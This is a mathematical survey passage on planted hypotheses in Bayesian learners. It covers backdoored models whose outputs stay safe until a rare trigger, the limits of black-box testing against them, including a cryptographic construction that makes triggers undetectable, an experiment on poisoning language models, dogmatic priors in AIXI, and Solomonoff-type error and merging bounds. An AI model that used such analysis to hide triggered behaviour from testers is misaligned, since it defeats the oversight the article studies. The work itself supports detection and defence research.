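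The same calculation applies to testers who can see only a model's outputs, with tests in place of training examples. Srivastava studies a model with a hidden internal switch. Its outputs match those of a safe model exactly on ordinary inputs but differ on triggers, which are rare in testing and more common in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. The testers must estimate the average harm in deployment, and how well they can do so depends on the number of tests multiplied by the trigger rate in testing.

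| n × r | Tests needed if r is one in a million | Chance of meeting a trigger | What random testing can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10% | Almost no chance to tell safe from unsafe |
| 1 | 1 million | 63% | Detection becomes possible |
| 3 | 3 million | 95% | Detection is likely |
| 4.6 | 4.6 million | 99% | Detection is very likely |

For tests drawn at random from the test distribution, Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the harm has an average error, in the worse of the safe and unsafe cases, of at least

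(trigger rate in deployment × L ÷ 4) × (1 − r)^n

where L is the difference in average harm between triggers and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − r)^n is the chance that the tests include no trigger. A safe and an unsafe model then leave identical records, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Suppose that half of all deployment inputs are triggers, L is 1 and ordinary inputs are harmless. The true harm is then either 0 or 0.5, and after 100,000 tests with r at one in a million, the error is still at least 0.11.

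Choosing each test based on earlier answers may not help. Srivastava scatters the triggers over the possible inputs with a random function, so every test has the same chance r of hitting one, however the testers choose it. The chance that n tests find a trigger is therefore at most n × r. The matching bound on the error in estimated harm is much weaker than the bound for random tests, because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. When n × r is at most 1/8, the bound is 7/32 × r × L, or about two in ten million with the numbers above.

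Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption to make triggers common in deployment but practically impossible for testers to find. Whoever supplies the deployment inputs holds a secret, unknown to the testers, that makes triggers easy to produce. No feasible amount of testing can then distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The result fails if the testers can run the model's internal check, because they could use it to construct triggers.

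Access to the model's internals removes r from the calculation. Srivastava considers a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state and reports, with some errors, whether the switch is on. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time in both states, the formula gives a requirement of about 62,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. That number is too low when the probe rarely reports a trigger, because the derivation counts every sample towards the average harm on reported triggers, although only samples with a reported trigger contribute to it.

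The comparison also changes two conditions at once, since the testers with the probe have samples from deployment and the testers without it do not. If half of the deployment inputs are triggers, testers given those samples would probably find one within a few tries even without a probe. A probe also needs to work on triggers, which is hard to verify until someone finds one. Srivastava's theorems concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models contain such switches.

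Testers can sometimes do better than random sampling when the problem has structure they can exploit. Kaur considers a search procedure that draws out harm 90 per cent of the time if the model is unsafe and 10 per cent of the time if it is acceptable. Kaur calculates that one attempt that finds no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses methods that break a rare event into a chain of more common steps, each with its own conditional probability. These methods require a measurable sign that an input is getting closer to the event. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with proof. If a proof covers all but one in a thousand of a program's inputs, testers can sample only the rest, which reduces the 3 billion runs to 3 million.

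### What the attacker's examples give the defender

An attacker who plants a component through poisoned training data must include enough examples for the model to learn the trigger. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with as many correctly labelled examples could learn it too. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the outputs attached to the training examples. A training procedure that makes the model follow the rule on new inputs has therefore learned the rule from those examples, and the defender could run the same procedure. If a rule is too hard for any efficient learner, poisoning cannot install it either.

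Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each run, the attacker and the defender trained copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples. The attacker's model had to produce a fixed response to triggers, and the defender's had to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko scored both on new inputs, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Secret rule | Trigger examples | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
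|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| Learnable | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| Learnable | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard to learn | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82 to 87 per cent on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

A second experiment varied the rule's complexity by requiring between one and ten features to be present together. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, in roughly threefold steps, and recorded the smallest at which each side reached 95 per cent accuracy. The attacker's median was either the same as the defender's or one step smaller.

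The defender in these comparisons received correct labels. When Kaneko instead obtained labels by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers and observing its responses, the defender did equally well for rules with one or two features, but needed about one step more data for rules with three to eight. With ten features, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

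These results are compatible with Srivastava's because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers, or with a way to find them. In the first experiment, half of all inputs were triggers. If triggers were one in a million of the defender's ordinary inputs, collecting 10,000 of them would take 10 billion inputs. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has full access to the model's weights, that the defender's examples are representative of the triggers, and that the attacker did not alter the weights directly. The argument does not cover a planted component that the hypothesis class contains without any attacker, because nobody then has a set of examples it was learned from.

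### When the learner's own actions decide what it sees

So far the inputs have come from outside, but a learner that acts can affect r through its choices. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which holds a mixture over all computable environments and chooses actions to maximise expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI never tests a false belief.

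Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and add a component to the original mixture. This component makes the same predictions as the original mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but predicts zero reward forever after the first deviation. They give the component a prior weight of 1/2 and scale the original mixture down to a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

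While the agent follows the policy, the disaster component's share of the posterior stays at 1 ÷ (1 + ε). Rewards range from 0 to 1, so a deviation has an expected value of at most ε ÷ (1 + ε), even if the rest of the mixture predicts the maximum reward for it. Following the policy is better whenever its expected value is above ε.

When ε is 0.01, the disaster component has 99 per cent of the weight and a deviation is worth at most 0.0099. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right. The agent will keep to this policy and earn a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half.

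The disaster component starts with odds of only 100 to 1, and a single deviation followed by any reward above zero would eliminate it. But the agent does not deviate, so r is zero. The agent's predictions can still be excellent. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value as it follows that policy. But the agent does not learn the value of the actions it avoids.

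Restricting the prior to simple descriptions does not clearly exclude this case. A universal prior depends on the universal computer chosen, which determines the length of each program. One might require that this computer and some reference computer need little extra code to run each other's programs. With ε at 0.01, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to run the reference computer's programs, and the reference computer needs extra code to describe the policy, which may be short. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference computer.

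The construction also works for other Bayesian agents whose actions affect what they observe, if we can reweight the prior freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to classes that do not contain the mixture by pairing each environment with a version that punishes deviation. Leike and Hutter give one notable exception for agents that look further and further ahead in environments where no action does permanent damage.

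Exploration makes r positive again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dogmatic prior among AIXI's failures and suggests Thompson sampling. In this method, an agent draws a component at random according to its weight and acts for a time as if it were true. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds random actions at a fixed rate to two universal agents and proves that they eventually come close to the best possible performance. How close they come depends on that rate. An agent that deviates at random once in a thousand steps has a 95 per cent chance of testing the disaster component within about 3,000 steps.

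Exploration is dangerous because the prediction of disaster might be true, and the agent can find out only by testing it. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because the optimum is then only the best that an agent could still do from there.

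## How many mistakes can planted components cause in total?

A planted component whose trigger never occurs can keep its weight indefinitely, but it doesn't harm the predictions. It causes error only when it defects, and the data then start to count against it. The total error that planted components can cause over an endless run of data therefore has a limit, which depends only on w, the truth's prior weight. Ray Solomonoff proved this in 1978 for a mixture over all computable distributions, and the same proof works for any countable class that contains the truth. It doesn't require independent data or a minimum trigger rate.

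### Solomonoff's bound

The proof starts from dominance: the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the truth gives it. For a sequence of any length, therefore,

ln(truth's probability of the sequence ÷ mixture's probability of the sequence) ≤ ln(1 ÷ w)

Like the log-odds, the left side is a sum with one term, ln(p ÷ q), for each observation, except that q is now the mixture's probability. When the truth generates the data, each term averages the KL divergence between the truth's forecast and the mixture's at that step. Taking averages on both sides gives

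expected sum of the divergences over all steps ≤ ln(1 ÷ w)

It remains to turn divergences into errors. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, use a standard inequality for this: the squared differences between two forecasts, added up over the possible symbols, never exceed the divergence between them. Hence

expected sum, over all steps and symbols, of (truth's probability − mixture's probability)² ≤ ln(1 ÷ w)

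The combined weight m of the planted components does not appear in the bound, so they affect it only through the prior weight they take from the truth. In the first example, where High had a prior weight of 0.02, the limit is 3.91. When the planted component defected at print 1,001, the mixture gave yes a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.75, which used up 0.49 of that limit. If w is 2^-20, the limit is 13.9, and each additional bit in the truth's description adds 0.69.

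If the total expected error is finite, the errors die out with probability 1. A bound on the rate at which expected error falls doesn't always guarantee this. Poland and Hutter (2006) point out in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that an expected error of about 1/n at step n is not enough. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, large errors could keep recurring forever, at longer and longer intervals.

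### From total error to a number of mistakes

A step is bad if the mixture's probability for some symbol is off by more than ε. Each bad step adds more than ε² to the total error, so the expected number of bad steps is at most ln(1 ÷ w) ÷ ε². If w is 2^-20 and ε is 0.1, this bound is 1,386.

An expected number is not yet a guarantee for a single run. A non-negative quantity has at most one chance in 100 of reaching 100 times its expectation, which gives a limit of 138,600 bad steps with 99 per cent confidence. Lattimore and colleagues quote a much sharper result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distances between the mixture's forecasts and the truth's add up, over all time, to at most

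ln(1 ÷ w) + 2 × ln(1 ÷ δ)

The error in any one symbol's probability is never larger than the Hellinger distance, so the 99 per cent limit falls to about 2,300 bad steps. Lattimore and colleagues prove a looser limit for the KL divergence, about 333 in this case compared with 23 for the Hellinger distance. They also show that this looser limit is close to the best possible. It is looser because of unlucky data, such as the run of ones from a fair coin described earlier, in which each additional one adds a larger divergence than the last.

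Some learners have to name a symbol instead of giving a probability. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a learner that guesses at random, using the mixture's probabilities, with one that does the same using the truth's. If the informed learner makes E wrong guesses on average, the other makes fewer than

ln(1 ÷ w) + √(2 × E × ln(1 ÷ w))

more. When High is true, even the informed learner guesses wrongly 37.5 per cent of the time, or 375,000 times in a million prints. A mixture with w at 2^-20 adds fewer than 3,240 wrong guesses to these. If the truth is deterministic, E is zero and the mixture makes at most 13.9 wrong guesses on average. Hutter remarks that this does not follow from the bound on squared errors, because errors that shrink like 1/n have a finite sum of squares and an infinite sum.

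An even simpler argument works when the truth is deterministic and the learner always guesses the symbol with the higher probability under the mixture. If a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the right symbol a probability of at most one half. Bayes' rule divides the truth's weight by that probability, so the weight at least doubles. The weight starts at w, never falls and cannot exceed 1, so the learner makes at most log₂(1 ÷ w) wrong guesses, whatever components are planted. This limit is 20 when w is 2^-20.

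All of these limits assume that the learner sees the right symbol after each guess. Chernov and colleagues give an example in which the learner finds out only whether its guess was correct, and the true sequence repeats one symbol forever. With 2^20 possible symbols, the learner may have to try nearly all of them, making about a million errors. Seeing the symbol once would have been enough to avoid this.

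### A learner that follows one component

The MAP learner has a much weaker guarantee than the mixture. Poland and Hutter study two variants of it under the name minimum description length (MDL). The first is the MAP learner described so far, which follows the heaviest component, and they prove that its expected total squared error is at most 21/w. The second looks separately at each possible next symbol, finds the component that best explains the data with that symbol added, and rescales the resulting scores into probabilities. Its limit is 1/w + ln(1/w). When w is 2^-20, the limits are about 22 million for the first variant and 1.05 million for the second, compared with 13.9 for the mixture.

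In the proof for the second variant, the extra error comes from rescaling the scores. A component's score is its prior weight times its likelihood. The highest score is always at least w times the truth's probability, so the dominance step still holds and contributes ln(1/w). But a different component may be best for each possible next symbol, so the scores of the continuations can add up to more than the score of the data so far. Rescaling them adds error, and the proof can only show that this error totals at most 1/w.

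Poland and Hutter show that an error of this order can occur by using the staggered class described earlier, in which the truth is an endless run of ones and each of N − 1 planted components switches to zeros at a different step. Let N be one million, so that w is one in a million. At every step, one surviving planted component predicts a zero while the truth predicts a one, and both have the same score. The second variant therefore gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 for 999,999 steps in a row, and its total squared error is about 500,000.

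The mixture does far better on the same class. Before step t there are N − t + 1 components left, and all but one of them predict the right symbol, so the mixture gives that symbol probability (N − t) ÷ (N − t + 1). Multiplying these fractions over all the steps cancels everything except 1/N. The mixture's total log loss, the sum of −ln(probability given to the symbol that occurred), is therefore exactly ln N, or 13.8 nats, and the bound holds with equality.

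For the variant that follows one component, the number of mistakes depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose the prior gives very slightly more weight to components that defect earlier, and the least weight to the truth. Then the remaining component with the most weight is always the next one to defect.

| Just before step | Truth's weight | Mixture's log loss so far | Mixture's log loss still to come | MAP learner's wrong guesses so far |
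|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 500,001 | 0.0002% | 0.7 | 13.1 | 500,000 |
| 900,001 | 0.001% | 2.3 | 11.5 | 900,000 |
| 999,001 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.9 | 999,000 |
| 999,991 | 10% | 11.5 | 2.3 | 999,990 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 13.8 | 0 | 999,999 |

A learner that guesses the mixture's more probable symbol makes one mistake, at step 999,999, when only the truth and one slightly heavier planted component remain. Chernov and colleagues offer the intuition that an error by the mixture eliminates about half of the hypotheses, while an error by a MAP learner may eliminate only one.

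As in the version with 1,000 hypotheses, the mixture can predict well while the planted components still hold weight. Halfway through the run, it gives the wrong symbol a probability of only two in a million, but the truth's weight is also only 2/N, or two in a million.

The MAP learner's guarantee is poor even when no component switches. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) takes a fair coin as the truth and adds rivals with fixed biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, ever closer to 1/2. With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, the MAP learner's expected total squared error is at least 12,000. But this error builds up very slowly. By the paper's formula, the expected squared error at a single step is below 0.008 after 10,000 flips. A rival with a fixed bias is wrong in the same way at every flip, so it cannot predict well at first and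 err later. Poland and Hutter regard this case as tolerable in practice, but they regard the staggered class, where the error stays large for about 1/w steps, as critical.

The difference matters in practice because, as Poland and Hutter observe, most working methods resemble the MAP learner. Training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is, in the abstract, a search for one good hypothesis, which then makes all the predictions.

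### When the errors come

A limit on the total error does not fix when the errors come, as the earlier example of components that all defect together showed. With N at one million, a joint defection adds 13.8 nats to the mixture's error, the same total as in the staggered case, whether it happens at the tenth step or the 10^100th. Since w is one in a million either way, it does not determine a step after which the learner is safe.

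A prior based on description length does not reliably penalise late defections. A component that waits until step T has to contain T in its program, which takes about 30 bits for most numbers with 30 binary digits. But some much larger numbers, such as 10^100 and 2^(2^100), have very short descriptions. The prior can therefore give more weight to a component that waits 10^100 steps than to one that waits 734,918,265.

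Let K(T) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints T. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros, and the learner uses the universal mixture, which contains every computable distribution and halves a component's weight for each bit in its description. Chernov and colleagues show that after T zeros, the mixture's probability that the next bit is a one is at most 2^-K(T), up to a constant factor. The probability is also at least about this large, because the component that switches to ones after T zeros has about this much weight. The error is therefore small at most steps but larger at steps whose number has a short description.

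These jumps shrink, but more slowly than any schedule a computer could produce. Suppose a program lists a limit for each step, and the limits fall towards zero. Let T be the first step whose limit is below 2^-k. The program and k together describe T in a constant number of bits plus at most about 2 × log₂ k. The error at T is therefore at least of the order of 1/k², which is far above 2^-k when k is large.

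*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the convergence as rapid, because on any computable sequence the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. For the run of zeros, the exceptions are roughly the steps whose numbers have a description shorter than their own binary digits, and there are infinitely many. Chernov and colleagues accept that, because the mixture is universal, no useful statements can be made about its accuracy at particular times. For simple classes of independent data, such statements are possible, and the error is typically of order 1/√n.

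### Errors still to come

After seeing some data, a learner can treat its posterior weights as a new prior and apply the same bound again. Chernov and colleagues note that the expected future divergence is then at most ln(1 ÷ the truth's posterior weight). In the first example, the 1,000 honest prints raise High's weight from 2 to 33 per cent and lower the bound from 3.91 to 1.10. Until the planted components defect, the truth's weight cannot rise above w ÷ (w + m), so the bound cannot fall below ln(1 + m ÷ w).

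In the staggered class half a million correct predictions reduce the loss still to come from 13.8 to 13.1.

For the universal mixture, Chernov and colleagues prove a bound in terms of what the data reveal. After n observations x, the expected total divergence still to come is at most

(K(truth given x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant

where K(truth given x) is the length of the shortest program that computes the truth when it has x as an input.

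The new bound fixes a weakness in Solomonoff's bound. Suppose every observation is the same picture, 512 by 512 pixels in 16.8 million possible colours, and the picture is as irregular as a random one. Describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors, even though anyone who had seen the picture two or three times would expect it again. Under the new bound, the loss after the first picture is at most a constant, because the first observation already contains all the information about the truth.

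The term K(n) grows with time. For most n it is at least log₂ n, so the bound allows a loss of about 14 nats after a million observations and 21 after a billion, even if x determines the truth completely. Chernov and colleagues prove that the term cannot simply be dropped. Their example is a sequence of n zeros followed by endless ones. A program that receives the n zeros can count them to find where the switch comes, so K(truth given x) is a small constant. The learner sees the same zeros, but it has also seen every shorter run, and nothing in the data shows that this run is the last. Its loss at the switch is therefore at least K(n) × ln 2 minus a constant.

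In this example, the true component switches away from predicting zeros, and the component that keeps predicting them turns out to be wrong. Until the switch, the data look the same as they would if the zeros continued and the switching component were the planted one.

Chernov and colleagues also give a finer bound without the length term. It uses a stricter measure of the information x contains about the truth, under which a program must work out the truth from x and still give the same answer if more data follow. The bound also includes a term for how untypical x is of the truth. For typical data, the bound no longer grows with n. In the example of zeros and ones, however, the stricter measure counts all the information needed to specify the date of the switch, because the zeros do not contain it. A learner could not use either bound as a warning, since no program can compute K.

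A finite class avoids that obstacle, but a learner's forecasts may still be accurate long before its estimate of their error is small. Lattimore and colleagues estimate the current error as the largest distance, adjusted for prior weights, between the mixture's forecast and that of any component the data have left plausible. In the equally weighted staggered class, the component about to defect is always still plausible. Halfway through the million steps, the estimated squared Hellinger distance is 1.997 out of a possible 2, while the actual value is 0.000002. The proved limit on the sum of the estimates contains a factor of 1/w and comes to about 184 million with 99 per cent confidence, while the corresponding limit for the actual errors is 23.

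### Errors on the predictions that matter

In many tasks only some of the predictions count. A learner that labels films one at a time as colour or black-and-white does not need to predict the next film. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) use this example in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* to show how loose Solomonoff's bound can become. The labelling rule may be short, but if the mixture predicts the whole stream of films and labels, w is the weight of a hypothesis that also describes which films turn up. That hypothesis may be extremely complex, which would make ln(1 ÷ w) correspondingly large.

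Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program computes the labelling rule within a fixed computable time limit, the universal mixture's squared errors on the labels add up to at most the order of k³ × (log k)⁴, however complex the inputs are. For arbitrary computable patterns in a sequence, their bound on the total squared error is exponential in k.

The plain sum of the errors has no finite limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for infinitely many N there are inputs on which the errors over N labels add up to at least the order of log N ÷ (log log N)². This growth is very slow, but it occurs even when the correct label is always 0. On a deterministic sequence that the mixture predicts as a whole, the same sum is at most ln(1 ÷ w). So if harm is proportional to the probability of a wrong label, a mixture that also has to predict its inputs does not limit the total harm. A component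 in such a mixture gains weight by predicting the inputs well, even if it then gets the labels wrong.

If the components instead take each input as given and assign probabilities only to the label, the sum of the errors on the labels is again finite. Chernov and colleagues likewise note that Solomonoff's original bound holds unchanged for predictions that depend on a given input.

### When one error is the whole harm

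A limit on total error is a good guarantee when each error does little harm and the learner can keep learning afterwards. A mail filter that made only 20 mistakes in its lifetime would be excellent. But when a system controls something irreversible, the first mistake may kill everyone, and a limit of 20 doesn't rule that mistake out.

The bounds also limit how much planted components can harm the learner's decisions. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the learner chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. Its regret at a step is the extra loss, in expectation under the truth, compared with the action it would have chosen had it known the truth. Chernov and colleagues bound the expected total of half the squared regret by ln(1 ÷ w). Each step with a regret above one half adds more than 1/8 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 8 × ln(1 ÷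 w), or about 110 when w is one in a million.

If a single such step is a catastrophe, the guarantee has to bring the expected number close to zero. For an expected number below one, w must be above 0.88. To keep the chance of one or more such steps below 1 per cent, w must be at least about 0.9988, which leaves at most one part in 800 for everything else in the class. Honest data can raise the truth's weight to that level only if the prior already put the planted-to-true ratio below about 1 in 800, because that ratio does not change until a defection.

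The requirement is weaker in special cases. If the truth is deterministic and the learner guesses the more probable symbol, planted components cannot cause a wrong guess while their combined weight is less than the truth's, so a ratio below 1 is enough once the other hypotheses have lost their weight. Planted components with much more combined weight may still cause no wrong guesses if they defect at different times, as in the staggered class, but the bound also has to hold for a class in which they all defect at once.

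The proof also assumes that the learner keeps receiving observations. After a defection, Bayes' rule reduces the weight on the planted components, which keeps the total number of mistakes finite. If the first defection disables the learner or its supervisors, the bound still holds, but the correction comes too late to help. Some learners therefore ask a trusted demonstrator to act whenever their higher-weight components disagree, so that the disagreement leads to a request for help instead of an error.

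## Do learners with different priors end up making the same predictions?

We can compare one learner's forecasts with another's, even though a learner cannot measure its own distance from the truth. A clean learner has a prior with no planted components, and a tainted learner has the same prior except that planted components hold a share m of the weight. If the two see the same data and come to make the same forecasts, the planted share no longer affects what the tainted learner predicts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under one condition, two learners' forecasts of the whole future converge.

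### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

After n observations, each learner gives a probability to every event in future data, such as "the next print is yes" or "no yes ever appears again". The total variation distance between the learners is the largest difference between their probabilities for any such event. It is 0 when they agree about everything and 1 when one is certain of something that the other rules out. The learners merge if this distance goes to zero as n grows.

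The condition is that the clean learner is absolutely continuous with respect to the tainted one. This means that every event with probability zero for the tainted learner also has probability zero for the clean one, including events that only an infinite sequence can settle. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture in quantitative economics, gives the example of two people watching a coin, one certain that its bias is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75. Both give every finite run of flips a positive probability. But the event "the share of heads tends to 0.30" has probability one for the first person and zero for the second. The distance between them therefore stays at 1, although their forecasts of the next flip differ by only 0.45.

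Suppose absolute continuity holds and the data come from the clean learner's distribution, meaning that a component is drawn from the clean prior and then generates the data. By the theorem, the distance between the learners' predictions then goes to zero with probability 1. The same is true when the data come from any single component with positive weight in that prior. If convergence had a positive probability of failing under that component, it would also have a positive probability of failing under the mixture, which the theorem rules out.

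The proof follows the ratio

Z = clean learner's probability of the data so far ÷ tainted learner's probability of the data so far

1. If the tainted learner's distribution generated the data, Z would be a martingale, like the ratio in Ville's inequality. A non-negative martingale settles down to a finite limit with probability 1.
2. Failing to settle therefore has probability zero for the tainted learner. By absolute continuity it also has probability zero for the clean learner, under whose distribution the limit is above zero.
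3. For any continuation of the data, the ratio of the two learners' probabilities is the final value of Z divided by its present value. Once Z has almost stopped moving, this is close to 1 on nearly all continuations, so no future event can have very different probabilities for the two learners.

The full proof also has to control rare continuations on which Z becomes very large.

### A clean prior and its tainted copy

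The tainted learner's probability for any event is (1 − m) times the clean learner's probability plus m times the planted components' probability. It is therefore at least (1 − m) times the clean learner's probability, so Z cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − m), which is 1.042 when m is 0.04. This bound implies absolute continuity, so the two learners merge for any m below 1, whatever the planted components are.

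Learners whose predictions merge in the limit can still differ widely before then. In the first example, High was true with w at 0.02, and a planted component with weight 0.04 defected at print 1,001. Just before that print, the tainted learner gave yes a probability of 0.26, while its clean copy would have given 0.75. If the planted component copies High after that print, the two learners agree almost perfectly from then on.

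The dominance argument behind Solomonoff's bound also gives a finite limit. When the data come from the clean prior, the expected sum of the divergences between the clean and tainted forecasts is at most ln(1 ÷ (1 − m)), which is 0.041 when m is 0.04. The gap at print 1,001 alone has a divergence of 0.53, about 13 times that limit. This doesn't contradict the limit, which applies to an average over everything in the clean prior, because High makes up only 1/48 of that prior.

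For a particular truth, the limit has to be larger. The truth makes up a fraction w ÷ (1 − m) of the clean prior, so the expected sum under the truth can exceed the average by a factor of at most (1 − m) ÷ w. Multiplying the two gives

expected sum of divergences between clean and tainted forecasts ≤ m ÷ w

This is the planted-to-true ratio, which was 2 in the example. At a ratio of 1 to 800, the expected difference between the two learners' probabilities for any event at a given step is at most 2.5 percentage points, no matter when the planted components defect. This limit applies from the first step, but it is small only if the prior makes the ratio small.

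Merging can fail if a planted component generates the data. Suppose the clean learner holds only High, Even and Low, in equal shares, and the machine switches after 1,000 prints from a yes rate of 0.75 to one of 0.01. The clean learner moves from High to Even about 190 prints after the switch and to Low after about 1,060. It then forecasts yes with probability 0.25 forever. A tainted learner with 4 per cent of its weight on a component that predicts this switch adopts the right forecast within a few prints of it. The clean learner gives probability zero to a long-run yes rate of 0.01, so its distance from the tainted learner tends to 1. Removing suspicious components from a prior has this drawback whenever one of them is true.

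The guarantee also fails when both priors give the truth zero weight. Suppose the clean learner holds only Even, the true bias is 0.75, and a planted component predicts 0.70 until it defects. Because 0.70 is closer to the truth, the planted component overtakes Even after about 110 prints on average, even if its prior weight is only one in a million. Z is still at most 1 ÷ (1 − m), but it now falls to zero, and the learners' forecasts move apart.

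A prior that gives the exact truth zero weight can still lead to good predictions if it covers values near the truth. QuantEcon simulates two learners who spread their belief over all biases, one initially expecting about 0.11 and the other about 0.89. On flips of a coin with bias 0.65, both learners' next-flip forecasts approach 0.65, and the distance between their probability distributions over all future flips falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips. But each learner's distribution stays at distance 1 from the true one, because it gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.65.

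### The near future and the distant future

Blackwell and Dubins's result is about strong merging, which requires agreement about the whole future. To understand when players in a long game reach an equilibrium, Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, also studied weak merging, which requires agreement only about events within some fixed number of steps. The learners who never agreed with the truth about the long-run share of heads still merge with it weakly.

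Weak and strong merging differ greatly for a component that waits before defecting. Until it is about to defect, its near-term forecasts match the truth, so a learner can satisfy weak merging almost perfectly while such components hold much of its weight. Strong merging also covers defections arbitrarily far in the future. Guaranteeing that waiting components will no longer affect the learner's predictions therefore requires strong merging, at least up to the horizon that matters.

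*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for strong merging, assuming only that the learner gives every finite run of data a positive probability. If absolute continuity fails, there are events to which the learner gives arbitrarily small probability but whose true probability stays above some fixed positive level. Suppose the learner had nevertheless merged with the truth by some step. One could then pick one of these events so unlikely that the learner would still give it almost no probability after any history up to that step. But its true probability would be substantial after some of those histories, which contradicts the merging.

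For distinct hypotheses about independent, identically distributed data, the true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's mixture exactly when the prior gives the truth positive weight. The learner's predictions about the whole future can therefore come to agree with the truth only if this condition, called realizability, holds.

Lehrer and Smorodinsky show in *Compatible Measures and Merging* that forecasts of the near future can converge without absolute continuity if they are allowed to differ at a vanishing fraction of steps. This makes the result unsuitable for planted components, because a component could defect once, at a chosen moment, and the result would still hold.

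In very large classes, two learners often can't merge strongly either. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo, 2012) notes that nonparametric priors often rule out one another's typical sequences. The paper uses a different kind of weak merging, introduced by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, that compares the averages of smooth quantities. Under that definition, a Bayesian learner merges with every other one exactly when its posterior is consistent at every possible truth. Some reasonable-looking priors lack this property.

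### Why the theorem gives no rate

Suppose the true sequence is an endless run of ones, and the clean learner knows this. The tainted learner gives half its prior weight to the true sequence and half to planted components, each of which predicts ones until some date and zeros afterwards. Each observed 1 eliminates the planted components that predicted a zero at that step. The distance between the learners is the posterior weight of the remaining planted components, which depends on how the prior distributes weight across their switching dates.

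| Prior weight of dates later than n, as a share of all planted weight | After 10 ones | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ 2^n | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 ÷ (n + 1) | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 ÷ log₂(n + 2) | 22% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| All dates at step 10^100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every row satisfies the theorem. All four tainted priors have the same m and w, so no waiting time that depends only on m and w can be right for all of them. In the third row, after a million ones, the tainted learner assigns a probability of about 3.5 in a billion to a zero at the next step, but still assigns 4.8 per cent to a zero appearing eventually.

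Pomatto and colleagues give an extreme version of the example. Half the prior goes to a process in which ones keep appearing forever. The other half is planted on processes that copy it up to some date and then produce only zeros, with the date spread evenly over all the whole numbers. Each date has weight zero, so no amount of data reduces the planted half. The learner's next-step forecasts are perfect, but it always gives probability 1/2 to the ones eventually stopping. Such a prior is only finitely additive, meaning that its probabilities add up correctly over finitely many events but not over infinitely many. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational belief permit it, but Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover it.

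With ordinary priors, the rate is missing because the forecasts cover an unlimited horizon. Solomonoff's bound limits the expected sum of next-step divergences from the truth to ln(1 ÷ w), where w is the prior weight on the truth. The divergence between forecasts of the next H steps is the expected sum of H next-step divergences. Each next-step divergence is counted in at most H of these forecasts, so the expected sum of the H-step divergences is at most H × ln(1 ÷ w). With w at 2^-20, the learner misjudges the probability of some event in the next observation by more than 0.1 at no more than 693 steps on average. For events in the next 1,000 observations, the limit is 693,000 steps, and for events in the whole future, the bound gives no finite limit.

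Convergence can be slow even without planted components. QuantEcon drew 80 coin biases from the prior of the learner who expected a bias of about 0.11 and ran both learners on each. Their average distance was 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest cases had biases below 0.004, where the other learner's prior density is tiny. The distance also doesn't have to shrink at every step. In a small example from the lecture, one observation raises the expected distance from 0.20 to 0.23.

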